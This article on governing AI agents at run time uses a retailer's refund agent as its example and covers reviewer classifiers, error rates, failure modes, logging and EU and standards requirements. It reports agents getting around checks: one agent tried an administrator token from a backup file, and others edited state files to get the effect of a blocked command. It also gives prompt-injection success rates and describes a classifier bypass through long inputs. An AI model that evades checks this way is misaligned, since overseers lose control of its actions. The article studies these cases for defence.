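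Delegation leaves another gap because the delegate follows its own path. Kaptein and colleagues propose that the delegate should report back at least the highest sensitivity of the data it accessed and any information barriers involved. In the bank example, the trading agent's reply would then carry a tag that the advisory agent's later checks could use. Kaptein and colleagues leave open whether a violation by the delegate should also count against the agent that delegated the task. A cautious approach could follow Abadi and Fournet's model, in which a program whose two parallel parts rejoin keeps only the rights that both parts still have.

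Inside one company, the policy engine can pass such information along by itself, but the retailer depends on what its vendor reports. If a fraud score arrives without tags, the retailer can treat it as harmless and risk missing a breach, or give it the highest sensitivity and hold up every outside message that follows.

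## Which decisions should wait for a check

Critics of execution-time governance expect results like holding up every outside message because one fraud score arrived without a tag. O'Reilly's *Fast paths and slow paths* predicts that checking every step will cause the delays, false alarms and single point of failure mentioned earlier, and will also lead teams to quietly bypass the controls. The article gives no measurements and relies on historical examples, such as early distributed databases that tried to coordinate every operation globally and failed under real load.

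Most steps would take what the article calls a fast path, within limits authorized in advance. Examples are searches of approved sources, tool calls within narrow permissions, and reasoning that the agent can still reverse. The company watches the agent throughout and can remove tools or narrow its searches if its behavior drifts. The slow path, where a step waits for a verdict, is meant to be rare. It is for steps that affect outside systems or people, touch sensitive data, move the agent from advising to acting, or use a tool in an unfamiliar way.

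A program can check a step against a fixed rule, a second model can judge it, or a person can approve it. The argument against checking every step is framed as if these very different checks were the same, but it applies mainly to judgment by a model or a person. The fast path already depends on fixed rules, because a permission has no effect unless a program compares each call with it.

### Delay

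If a task has *n* steps and each waits *t* seconds for a check, the checks add *n* × *t* seconds.

| What each step waits for | Seconds per step | 100-step coding task | Five-step refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule | 0.01 | 1 second | 0.05 seconds |
| A second model | 2 | 200 seconds | 10 seconds |
| A person | 30 | 50 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

The times per step are illustrative, but 10 milliseconds is realistic for checking a rule. *Zanzibar* describes the system that checks permissions in Google's Calendar, Drive, YouTube and other services. The system handles millions of requests per second and answers 95% of them in under 10 milliseconds. AgenticRei's preliminary timings were similar. A rule that must first fetch an order from a slow database would take longer.

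The two-second figure for a second model is a guess. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that each check by Claude Code's classifier adds a round trip before the action, but doesn't give the time in seconds. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak say that the coding-tool company Cursor chose a small model for its reviewer to keep it fast. Reducing the model's reasoning didn't always help. A model that had trouble applying the policy could take longer and give a worse answer.

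Developers of coding agents reduce the delay mainly by sending few steps to the second model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's Codex inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox that restricts file and network access, and ran without review. The other 720 went to a second model for review. At that rate, a 100-step task needs about seven reviews, which would take 14 seconds at two seconds each.

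Delay is a strong reason not to ask a person about every step, and a fairly strong reason not to have a model judge every step of a long task. It is a weak reason to skip checks on the refund. Even if a model judged all five calls, the customer would wait 10 seconds longer, and many deployed agents already take minutes to respond.

### False alarms

Suppose an agent makes *N* calls a day, *b* of them bad. A checker that detects a share *d* of the bad calls and wrongly stops a share *f* of the sound ones will produce

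bad calls caught = d × b and sound calls stopped = f × (N − b)

If an agent makes 10,000 calls, 10 of them bad, and a checker catches 95% of the bad calls and wrongly stops 2% of the good ones, it will on average stop 9.5 bad calls and about 200 good ones. Fewer than one in 20 stops is justified. All four inputs are illustrative, and the number of bad calls is the least certain.

Anthropic has published measured error rates for Claude Code's two-stage classifier. The first stage is a quick yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking. If it flags a call, the model checks the call again, reasoning before it decides. The table applies each arrangement's error rates to the same 10,000 calls.

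| Checker | False-alarm rate | Sound calls stopped | Bad calls caught, out of 10 | Share of stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 2% | 200 | 9.5 | 4.5% |
| Anthropic's quick filter alone | 8.5% | 849 | 9.3 | 1.1% |
| Both of Anthropic's stages | 0.4% | 40 | 8.3 | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but misses an additional one in 10 bad calls. The false-alarm rates come from 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees, but the detection rates come from only 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The full system missed about nine of those. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

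Error rates also depend heavily on the kind of work. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same product on requests written to leave the scope or risk of a task unclear. Of the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and stopped 31.9% of the sound ones. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the harder workload. A retailer would have to measure the rates on its own refunds.

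The harm from a false alarm depends on whether the task can continue. If every alarm ended the task, a 0.4% false-alarm rate would end 33% of tasks with 100 reviewed steps (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰), assuming the errors are independent. A 2% rate would end 87%. These checkers therefore return the refusal to the agent and let it try something else. In the OpenAI snapshot, the reviewer refused seven of the 720 actions. The agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

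Gomes and McPeak report a similar pattern at Cursor, where the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's enterprise customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. These figures show that the checks interrupt people less, but not how many of the blocks were correct.

Letting an agent try again after a refusal is also risky, because it may look for a way around the check. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) put a gate with fixed rules in front of several coding agents. The agents requested a forbidden operation in only five of 90 steps, all involving OpenCode. In one of those steps, OpenCode tried every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate refused it seven times.

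Repeated refusals should therefore stop the agent at some point. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex ends its turn after three refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three in a row or 20 in total. When it runs unattended and has nobody to ask, the current version blocks the action and keeps working, whereas earlier versions ended the run. A retailer would do better to pass the case to its staff, since it is a bad sign when a support agent keeps looking for another way to make a refused payment.

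### What a second model can judge

Companies disagree about how much information to give a reviewing model. Anthropic gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The explanations could lead the classifier to approve a bad call, and the results could contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including both made the classifier worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's request.

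OpenAI's reviewer receives tool results, and Cursor's can open files. A reviewer might need such access to judge a command like "python script.py", because the command's safety depends on what the script contains.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with the classifier, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol running with Codex's reviewer. Most of the difference evidently came from the agents, because without a reviewer, an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The test therefore doesn't show which design is better. OpenAI also released a new version of its reviewer after the test.

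A classifier that doesn't receive tool results can't check whether the refund's destination account came from the order record or from a forged delivery note. The retailer can leave that comparison to the fixed rule on arguments, and can also have a program attach a trusted note to the result, as Claude Code allows.

Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its classifier had missed and found that it had usually identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. For a coding agent, the user's wishes are at least the right standard. The retailer's user is a customer who may be dishonest, so its reviewer would have to judge the agent's actions against company policy instead. Error rates from coding agents are therefore a poor guide to how well the retailer's reviewer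 would perform.

The classifier looks better when compared with manual approval. Besides its test with hired testers, Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users who choose manual approval may do different work, which could explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

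### Ways around the check

O'Reilly's prediction that teams will bypass controls has good support, though the evidence concerns requests for human approval. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed any Python program. Claude Code ignores such broad rules while its classifier is on. People have much less reason to avoid a fixed rule that takes 10 milliseconds, unless it often blocks legitimate work.

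An agent can also get around a check without anyone changing the settings. Claude Code lets the agent edit files in the current project without consulting the classifier, because the user can review and undo those edits later. In the test by Ji and colleagues, 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits of this kind. With these included, 81% of the unauthorized actions got through. When the usual cleanup command wasn't available, agents edited the files that record the system's state, which had an equivalent effect.

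The retailer could make the same mistake with order records by letting the agent edit an order's status without a check. If another program runs overnight and pays every order marked "refund approved", changing an order to that status triggers a payment. The retailer has to decide which actions take the fast path based on what they cause, whichever tool the agent uses.

### Which refund steps should wait

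The usual reasons to make a step wait are that it is hard to undo, involves sensitive data, reaches an outside recipient, is new for this agent, or involves a large amount.

| Step | Hard to undo | Sensitive data | Outside recipient | New | Amount | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the policy library | No | No | No | No | – | Rule on the document version |
| Look up the order | No | Yes | No | No | – | Rule that the order belongs to the customer |
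| Ask the vendor for a fraud check | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – | Fixed form, or a second model for free text |
| Pay €180 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Only with a new account | €180 | Rule on the arguments, then a manager if needed |
| Email the customer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – | Template, or a second model for free text |

Four of the five steps meet at least one criterion, so this agent will often take the slow path. At 2,000 refunds a day, 8,000 steps would have to wait for a check. People couldn't check that many, but rule checks at 10 milliseconds each would add a total of only 80 seconds of waiting a day.

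The criteria also conflict. The email can't be undone, but a mistake in it is often minor. The retailer may recover a wrong payment, but if it doesn't, it could lose more than it would from a mistaken email. Suppose the retailer allows refunds to another account when the original card has expired. A €20 refund to a new account should wait because it is unfamiliar, and a €180 refund to the original card should wait because it is large. A manager who has time to check only one needs a way to compare them.

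One way is to compare the loss a check would prevent with what the check costs. Waiting is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × w

where *p* is the chance that the step is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, *c* is the cost of the check, and *w* is the cost of stopping a sound step. As before, *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Irreversibility, sensitivity and amount all increase *L*. Novelty increases *p*, and an outside recipient can increase both.

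Suppose a manager's 30-second review costs €0.25 and catches 60% of mistakes, roughly the rate in Yan's experiment, without stopping any correct refunds. If one in 1,000 refunds to the original card is wrong, reviewing the €180 refund prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.6 × €180, or €0.11, less than the review costs. If one in 20 refunds to a new account is wrong, reviewing the €20 refund prevents an average loss of €0.60.

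With these invented numbers, the January rule sends the wrong refund to the manager. But if one damage claim in 100 is false and a manager can spot 60% of them, reviewing the €180 refund prevents an average loss of €1.08, and the rule makes sense again. Before setting a limit, the retailer therefore has to decide which mistakes it expects the manager to catch. The formula is less useful for harm that is hard to price, such as revealing a customer's medical reason for returning a product, and a fixed prohibition suits that case better.

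### When the checker fails

A checker can crash, respond too late or return something unreadable. A system fails open if the step runs anyway, and fails closed if it doesn't.

Google had a failure of this kind on 12 June 2025. Its Service Control program checks API requests against policies and quotas. According to Google's incident report, which the programmer Willison (2025) quotes, a policy update contained blank fields by mistake. Google's databases copied the update around the world within seconds, and it crashed Service Control everywhere. Google had released the faulty code one region at a time, but that code didn't run until the policy arrived. A company should therefore introduce new rules gradually, as it does new code.

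A central checker can also be very dependable. *Zanzibar* reports availability above 99.999% over three years, equivalent to less than 16 minutes of complete outage. Having a single point of failure is a risk, but it doesn't justify leaving steps unchecked.

After the 2025 outage, Google said it would change Service Control to fail open, according to the copy of its report on Ventrata's status page. Failing open is reasonable for a quota check, because letting some customers exceed their quotas for an hour does less damage than stopping everyone's work.

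Claude Code blocks an action if its classifier is overloaded or returns an unreadable answer, though the agent can try again. If the conversation has grown too long for the classifier, Claude Code asks the user to decide in interactive sessions, according to Anthropic's error guide. Reading and ordinary edits within the project continue because they don't need the classifier.

The main argument for failing closed is that an attacker may be able to cause the failure. If actions went through unchecked whenever a conversation was too long for the classifier, an attacker could bypass it by adding text.

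In ordinary traffic, failing open for a short time may do little harm. If 10 of the retailer's 10,000 daily calls are bad and the calls are spread evenly over the day, a one-hour outage leaves about 417 calls unchecked, of which fewer than one is bad on average. Failing closed would delay 83 refunds by up to an hour. But this estimate of bad calls doesn't hold if an attacker has caused the outage or knows about it.

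The retailer can choose differently for each step. A search of the policy library can fail open if the payment still has to pass its own check. The order lookup should fail closed, because the ownership rule keeps other customers' records out of the context. Payments and emails should also fail closed, but the harness can queue them until the checker recovers. If only the second model is down, emails written from a template can still go out, because a fixed rule is enough to check them.

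An agent needs to be told whether a check rejected a step or returned no result. OpenAI reports timeouts to Codex separately from rejections and tells it that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action is unsafe. Without that distinction, a support agent might tell a customer that the retailer had rejected her claim when the check had only timed out.

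## What laws and standards require of a running agent

The retailer has to make most of these choices itself, because the law rarely specifies when a company must check an agent's step. A legal duty can require a company to prevent a bad step, to keep a record of it, or to have a documented process such as staff training. An auditor who visits once a year can examine the process and sample the record, but can't stop a payment that has already gone out.

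### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. Annex III lists high-risk uses in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. AI built into products that EU safety law regulates can also be high-risk.

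An agent that handles refunds for a coffee machine doesn't fit any of these uses. The vendor's fraud score probably doesn't either, since Annex III covers creditworthiness assessments but exempts the detection of financial fraud. The agent would fit if the retailer let it decide who may pay in installments or had it rank job applicants. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, includes credit scoring and employment screening among its examples of high-risk systems. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people.

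The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Many compliance guides still give the original date of 2 August 2026, which was postponed by the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley. Article 50 already requires developers of ordinary agents to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI.

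Three articles of the Act apply most directly to a high-risk agent while it runs. The Act calls the developer of a system its provider and a company that uses the system its deployer.

| Article | Main duty | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | The provider builds a system that automatically records events throughout its life | A record |
| 14, human oversight | The provider designs the system so that people can interpret its output, override it and stop it | The ability to intervene |
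| 26, deployers' duties | The deployer follows the instructions, assigns competent overseers, monitors the system and keeps its logs | A process and a record |

Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it requires human approval before an action in only one case. If a high-risk system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The legislators evidently chose not to require prior approval elsewhere.

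A stop button may not be enough for a fast agent. If a recruitment agent can reject 500 applicants and email them all within a minute, a person watching a screen has no real chance to override a rejection. The provider would probably have to hold the rejections until someone could review them. No court has tested this interpretation of Article 14, because the duty doesn't apply yet.

Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. It can do this only if someone is monitoring the system. An IAPP article points out that an organizational chart doesn't prove someone is doing so. Better evidence would be a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for intervening, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

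### What the GDPR requires at each step of the refund

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies to the refund agent because it covers personal data regardless of the system's risk class. Four of its duties correspond to steps in the refund.

| Duty | Step | What it means for that step |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimization, Article 5 | Look up the order | The agent opens the order in dispute and leaves the rest of the customer's history closed |
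| Purpose limitation, Article 5 | Ask the vendor for a fraud check | The vendor uses the details for purposes compatible with those for which the retailer collected them |
| Security, Article 32 | Email the customer | The retailer takes measures, in proportion to the risk, against sending her details to someone else |
| Automated decisions, Article 22 | Pay or refuse the €180 | The customer has rights if software alone makes a decision that significantly affects her |

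The harness can't enforce purpose limitation after the call, so the retailer's contract has to prohibit the vendor from using the details for other purposes, such as adding them to a file it sells to other shops.

The GDPR's security duty comes closer to requiring prevention, because an email to the wrong person exposes data as soon as that person reads it. The regulation doesn't specify the method, so a template, a blocked recipient or a policy check could each be an appropriate measure. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a leak doesn't by itself prove a company's measures were inadequate, but that the company has to prove they were adequate. A retailer that only reviewed its agent's emails once a quarter would struggle to prove this if a simple check on the recipient's address would have stopped the leak.

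Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Paying the customer is unlikely to cause a dispute, but refusing could fall under the article, for instance if consumer law entitles her to the money. The retailer may still automate the decision if its contract with her makes that necessary, but it must then let her get a human review, give her side and contest the result. She can use these rights after a refusal, so the retailer needs a way to reverse refusals more than it needs someone to approve each one.

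The vendor's score may be an automated decision too. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the vendor's scoring might be subject to Article 22 if a retailer refuses every claim above a certain fraud score.

Regulators are still working out how the rules apply to agents. *Agentic AI*, a post on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, lists recent commentary from the French, British and Spanish data protection authorities.

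### What NIST, Singapore and OWASP recommend

The agent guidance from these three bodies is voluntary, but it comes closer than the AI Act to calling for checks at execution.

NIST began in February 2026 with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in which Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how a company can apply least privilege when it can't fully predict at deployment what an agent will do. They proposed a project on identifying agents, linking them to the people they act for, and logging what they do. The project would leave out plain retrieval systems and, at first, agents from untrusted outside sources. NIST separately asked for information on how to secure agents.

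The project's answers so far are ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. They call for deterministic access decisions and for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST also holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient," and concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet.

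NIST is wary of relying on human approval. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* reports that an earlier post in the series, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), lists the overuse of human approval among the bad practices that companies are reviving, along with shared credentials and overly broad access. According to the Japanese technology site @IT, the post also describes an alternative, a "flight plan" that a person approves in advance and that limits what the agent may do. A program still has to check each step against the plan.

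NIST has also published incident response practices with two US security agencies, but ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes them as guidance for developers training and evaluating frontier models. A retailer could still borrow the practice of confirming that an agent is contained before letting it resume work.

Singapore's government launched its framework for agentic AI in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists its four steps: assess the risks and limit the agent's powers, keep people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and inform and train users. For the refund, the critical points would naturally be the payment and the email. The May version also addresses automation bias, the tendency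 to trust a machine's output too much, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

OWASP, an open community for software security, published a list of ten agentic risks in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) pairs most of the risks with real incidents. Eight of the ten correspond roughly to the kinds of runtime decision.

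| Kind of decision | Related OWASP risks |
|---|---|
| Retrieval choice | Goal hijack; memory and context poisoning |
| API call | Tool misuse; identity and privilege abuse; unexpected code execution |
| Data exposure | No separate entry |
| Delegation | Supply chain vulnerabilities; insecure communication between agents; cascading failures |

The other two are rogue agents and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, appears under goal hijack. That category fits an attack, but the list has no obvious place for an agent that overshares without an attacker. The database deletion at Replit appears under rogue agents, though the agent's excessive access is the more useful lesson for a retailer.

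OWASP moved from listing risks towards enforcing rules in September 2026, when it took over the Agent Control Standard. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes hooks where a company can apply its policies while the agent runs. Pillar Security, a vendor that contributed to the standard, says the hooks cover knowledge retrieval, tool calls, responses and the start of a subagent, so they reach all four kinds of decision. At each hook, a separate "Guardian Agent" can permit, deny, modify, ask about or defer the step. The standard specifies where checks connect to the agent, but each company or vendor decides what to check.

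NIST, OWASP and Singapore all want companies to limit an agent's powers before it starts, but they differ on how to decide whether an action may go ahead at execution. NIST wants deterministic access decisions, whereas OWASP's standard allows a guardian that uses a language model. Singapore puts more weight on human accountability. A retailer could satisfy all three by using a fixed rule to authorize the payment, a model to check free text in the email, and a manager to approve large refunds.

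### What a usable record contains

A log entry that reads "refund tool called, success" proves very little. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* recommends recording the agent's identity, the action and its target, the policy decision with a short reason, the outcome, and an identifier that links the steps of one task. An investigator also needs to know whom the agent represented, what information it used, and which version of each rule applied. An entry for the €180 refund might look like this.

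| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task and time | Task 20871, 7 October 2026, 14:32:08 |
| Agent | Support agent, configuration 14 |
| Person represented | Customer 5530, logged in; the retailer's own authority for the payment |
| Proposed step | Refund €180 for order 88213 to the original card |
| Data relied on | Order 88213 as read at 14:31:40; refund policy in force on 20 August; fraud result V-771 |
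| Rule version | Refund rule 3, all conditions true; approval rule 1, amount above €150 |
| Decision | Held for a manager; manager 12 approved at 14:40:51 |
| Outcome | Paid at 14:40:53, payment reference P-6604 |

The policy date shows why the customer got an immediate refund even though the retailer had changed its terms on 1 September. The logs in the O'Reilly example of outdated policies lacked this field. The rule version lets an auditor run the same check on the same facts. Blocked steps need to be logged too, since a series of them may be the first sign that someone is manipulating the agent.

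The entry leaves out the agent's own explanation. OWASP AI Exchange treats a model's stated reasoning as output that may not reflect the computation behind the decision. If the retailer records the explanation, it should label it as the agent's statement and keep it separate from the facts.

The agent also must not be able to edit the log. OWASP AI Exchange recommends storage that reveals tampering, for example by signing each entry and having an independent service certify the time, so that whoever holds the signing key can't backdate an entry. An entry can still be false, because the signature only shows that nobody has changed it since it was signed.

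### When the log holds the data it should protect

A complete record would include the email's text, the order and the customer's messages, so the log would be a second copy of the data the checks were protecting. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, notes that logs of decisions about individuals are likely to be personal data under the GDPR. The GDPR's data minimization rule therefore applies to the log too.

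The example entry reduces the problem by using references. A reader who wants the customer's address has to open order 88213 in the order system, which checks permissions again. But if the order changes, the reference no longer shows what the agent saw, so the order system has to keep the earlier version.

Another option is to store a hash, a short code computed from the data. The retailer can later recompute the code to confirm that a document hasn't changed, without keeping a copy in the log. Hashing works poorly for short, predictable data. If a log shows the hash of a 16-digit card number along with its first six and last four digits, only a million combinations remain, and the card's check digit cuts that to 100,000. A computer can hash them all and find the match in well under a second. The retailer should add a secret key to the computation or store the payment company's reference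 instead.

Deleting a customer's details is awkward when the log is designed to reveal any change. The retailer can encrypt each customer's details with a separate key stored outside the log. Destroying that key makes the details unreadable but leaves the entries and signatures intact.

Article 26 of the AI Act sets a minimum of six months for keeping a high-risk system's logs, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR sets no number but forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. Article 12 of the AI Act contains no retention period, although OWASP AI Exchange describes it as expecting records over several years. Since the refund agent isn't high-risk, the retailer can base its retention period on how long customers have to dispute a refund.

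### Where a periodic audit would be enough

None of these laws generally requires a company to check every step an agent takes before it runs. The AI Act requires two confirmations for biometric identification, and its other duties for running systems concern the ability to intervene, monitoring and logs. The legal case for execution-time governance rests more on the GDPR, which makes the retailer responsible for what happens to the data. If the retailer has a duty to prevent a disclosure, an audit afterwards can't fulfil it.

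An audit that samples an agent's emails may miss improper disclosures. Suppose one refund email in 1,000 reveals something it shouldn't. An auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen emails has about a 90% chance of finding no such email (0.999¹⁰⁰). At 2,000 emails a day, the agent would send about 180 of them in a 90-day quarter. Reading 3,000 emails would give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one, but only after it had been sent.

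The law still doesn't require the retailer to check each email, since the retailer can also prevent the disclosure by using a template or removing the email tool. Sending free text without a check is harder to defend, because the retailer can't show in advance that the content will be appropriate.

An audit suits duties that change slowly. It can show whether overseers have had training, whether the vendor's contract limits what the vendor may do with the data, and whether someone can retrieve the logs. It is also a good way to detect the gradual drift in refund decisions described earlier. Article 32 of the GDPR calls for regular testing of security measures where appropriate, so a retailer that checks every payment as it happens may still need to audit the checks.
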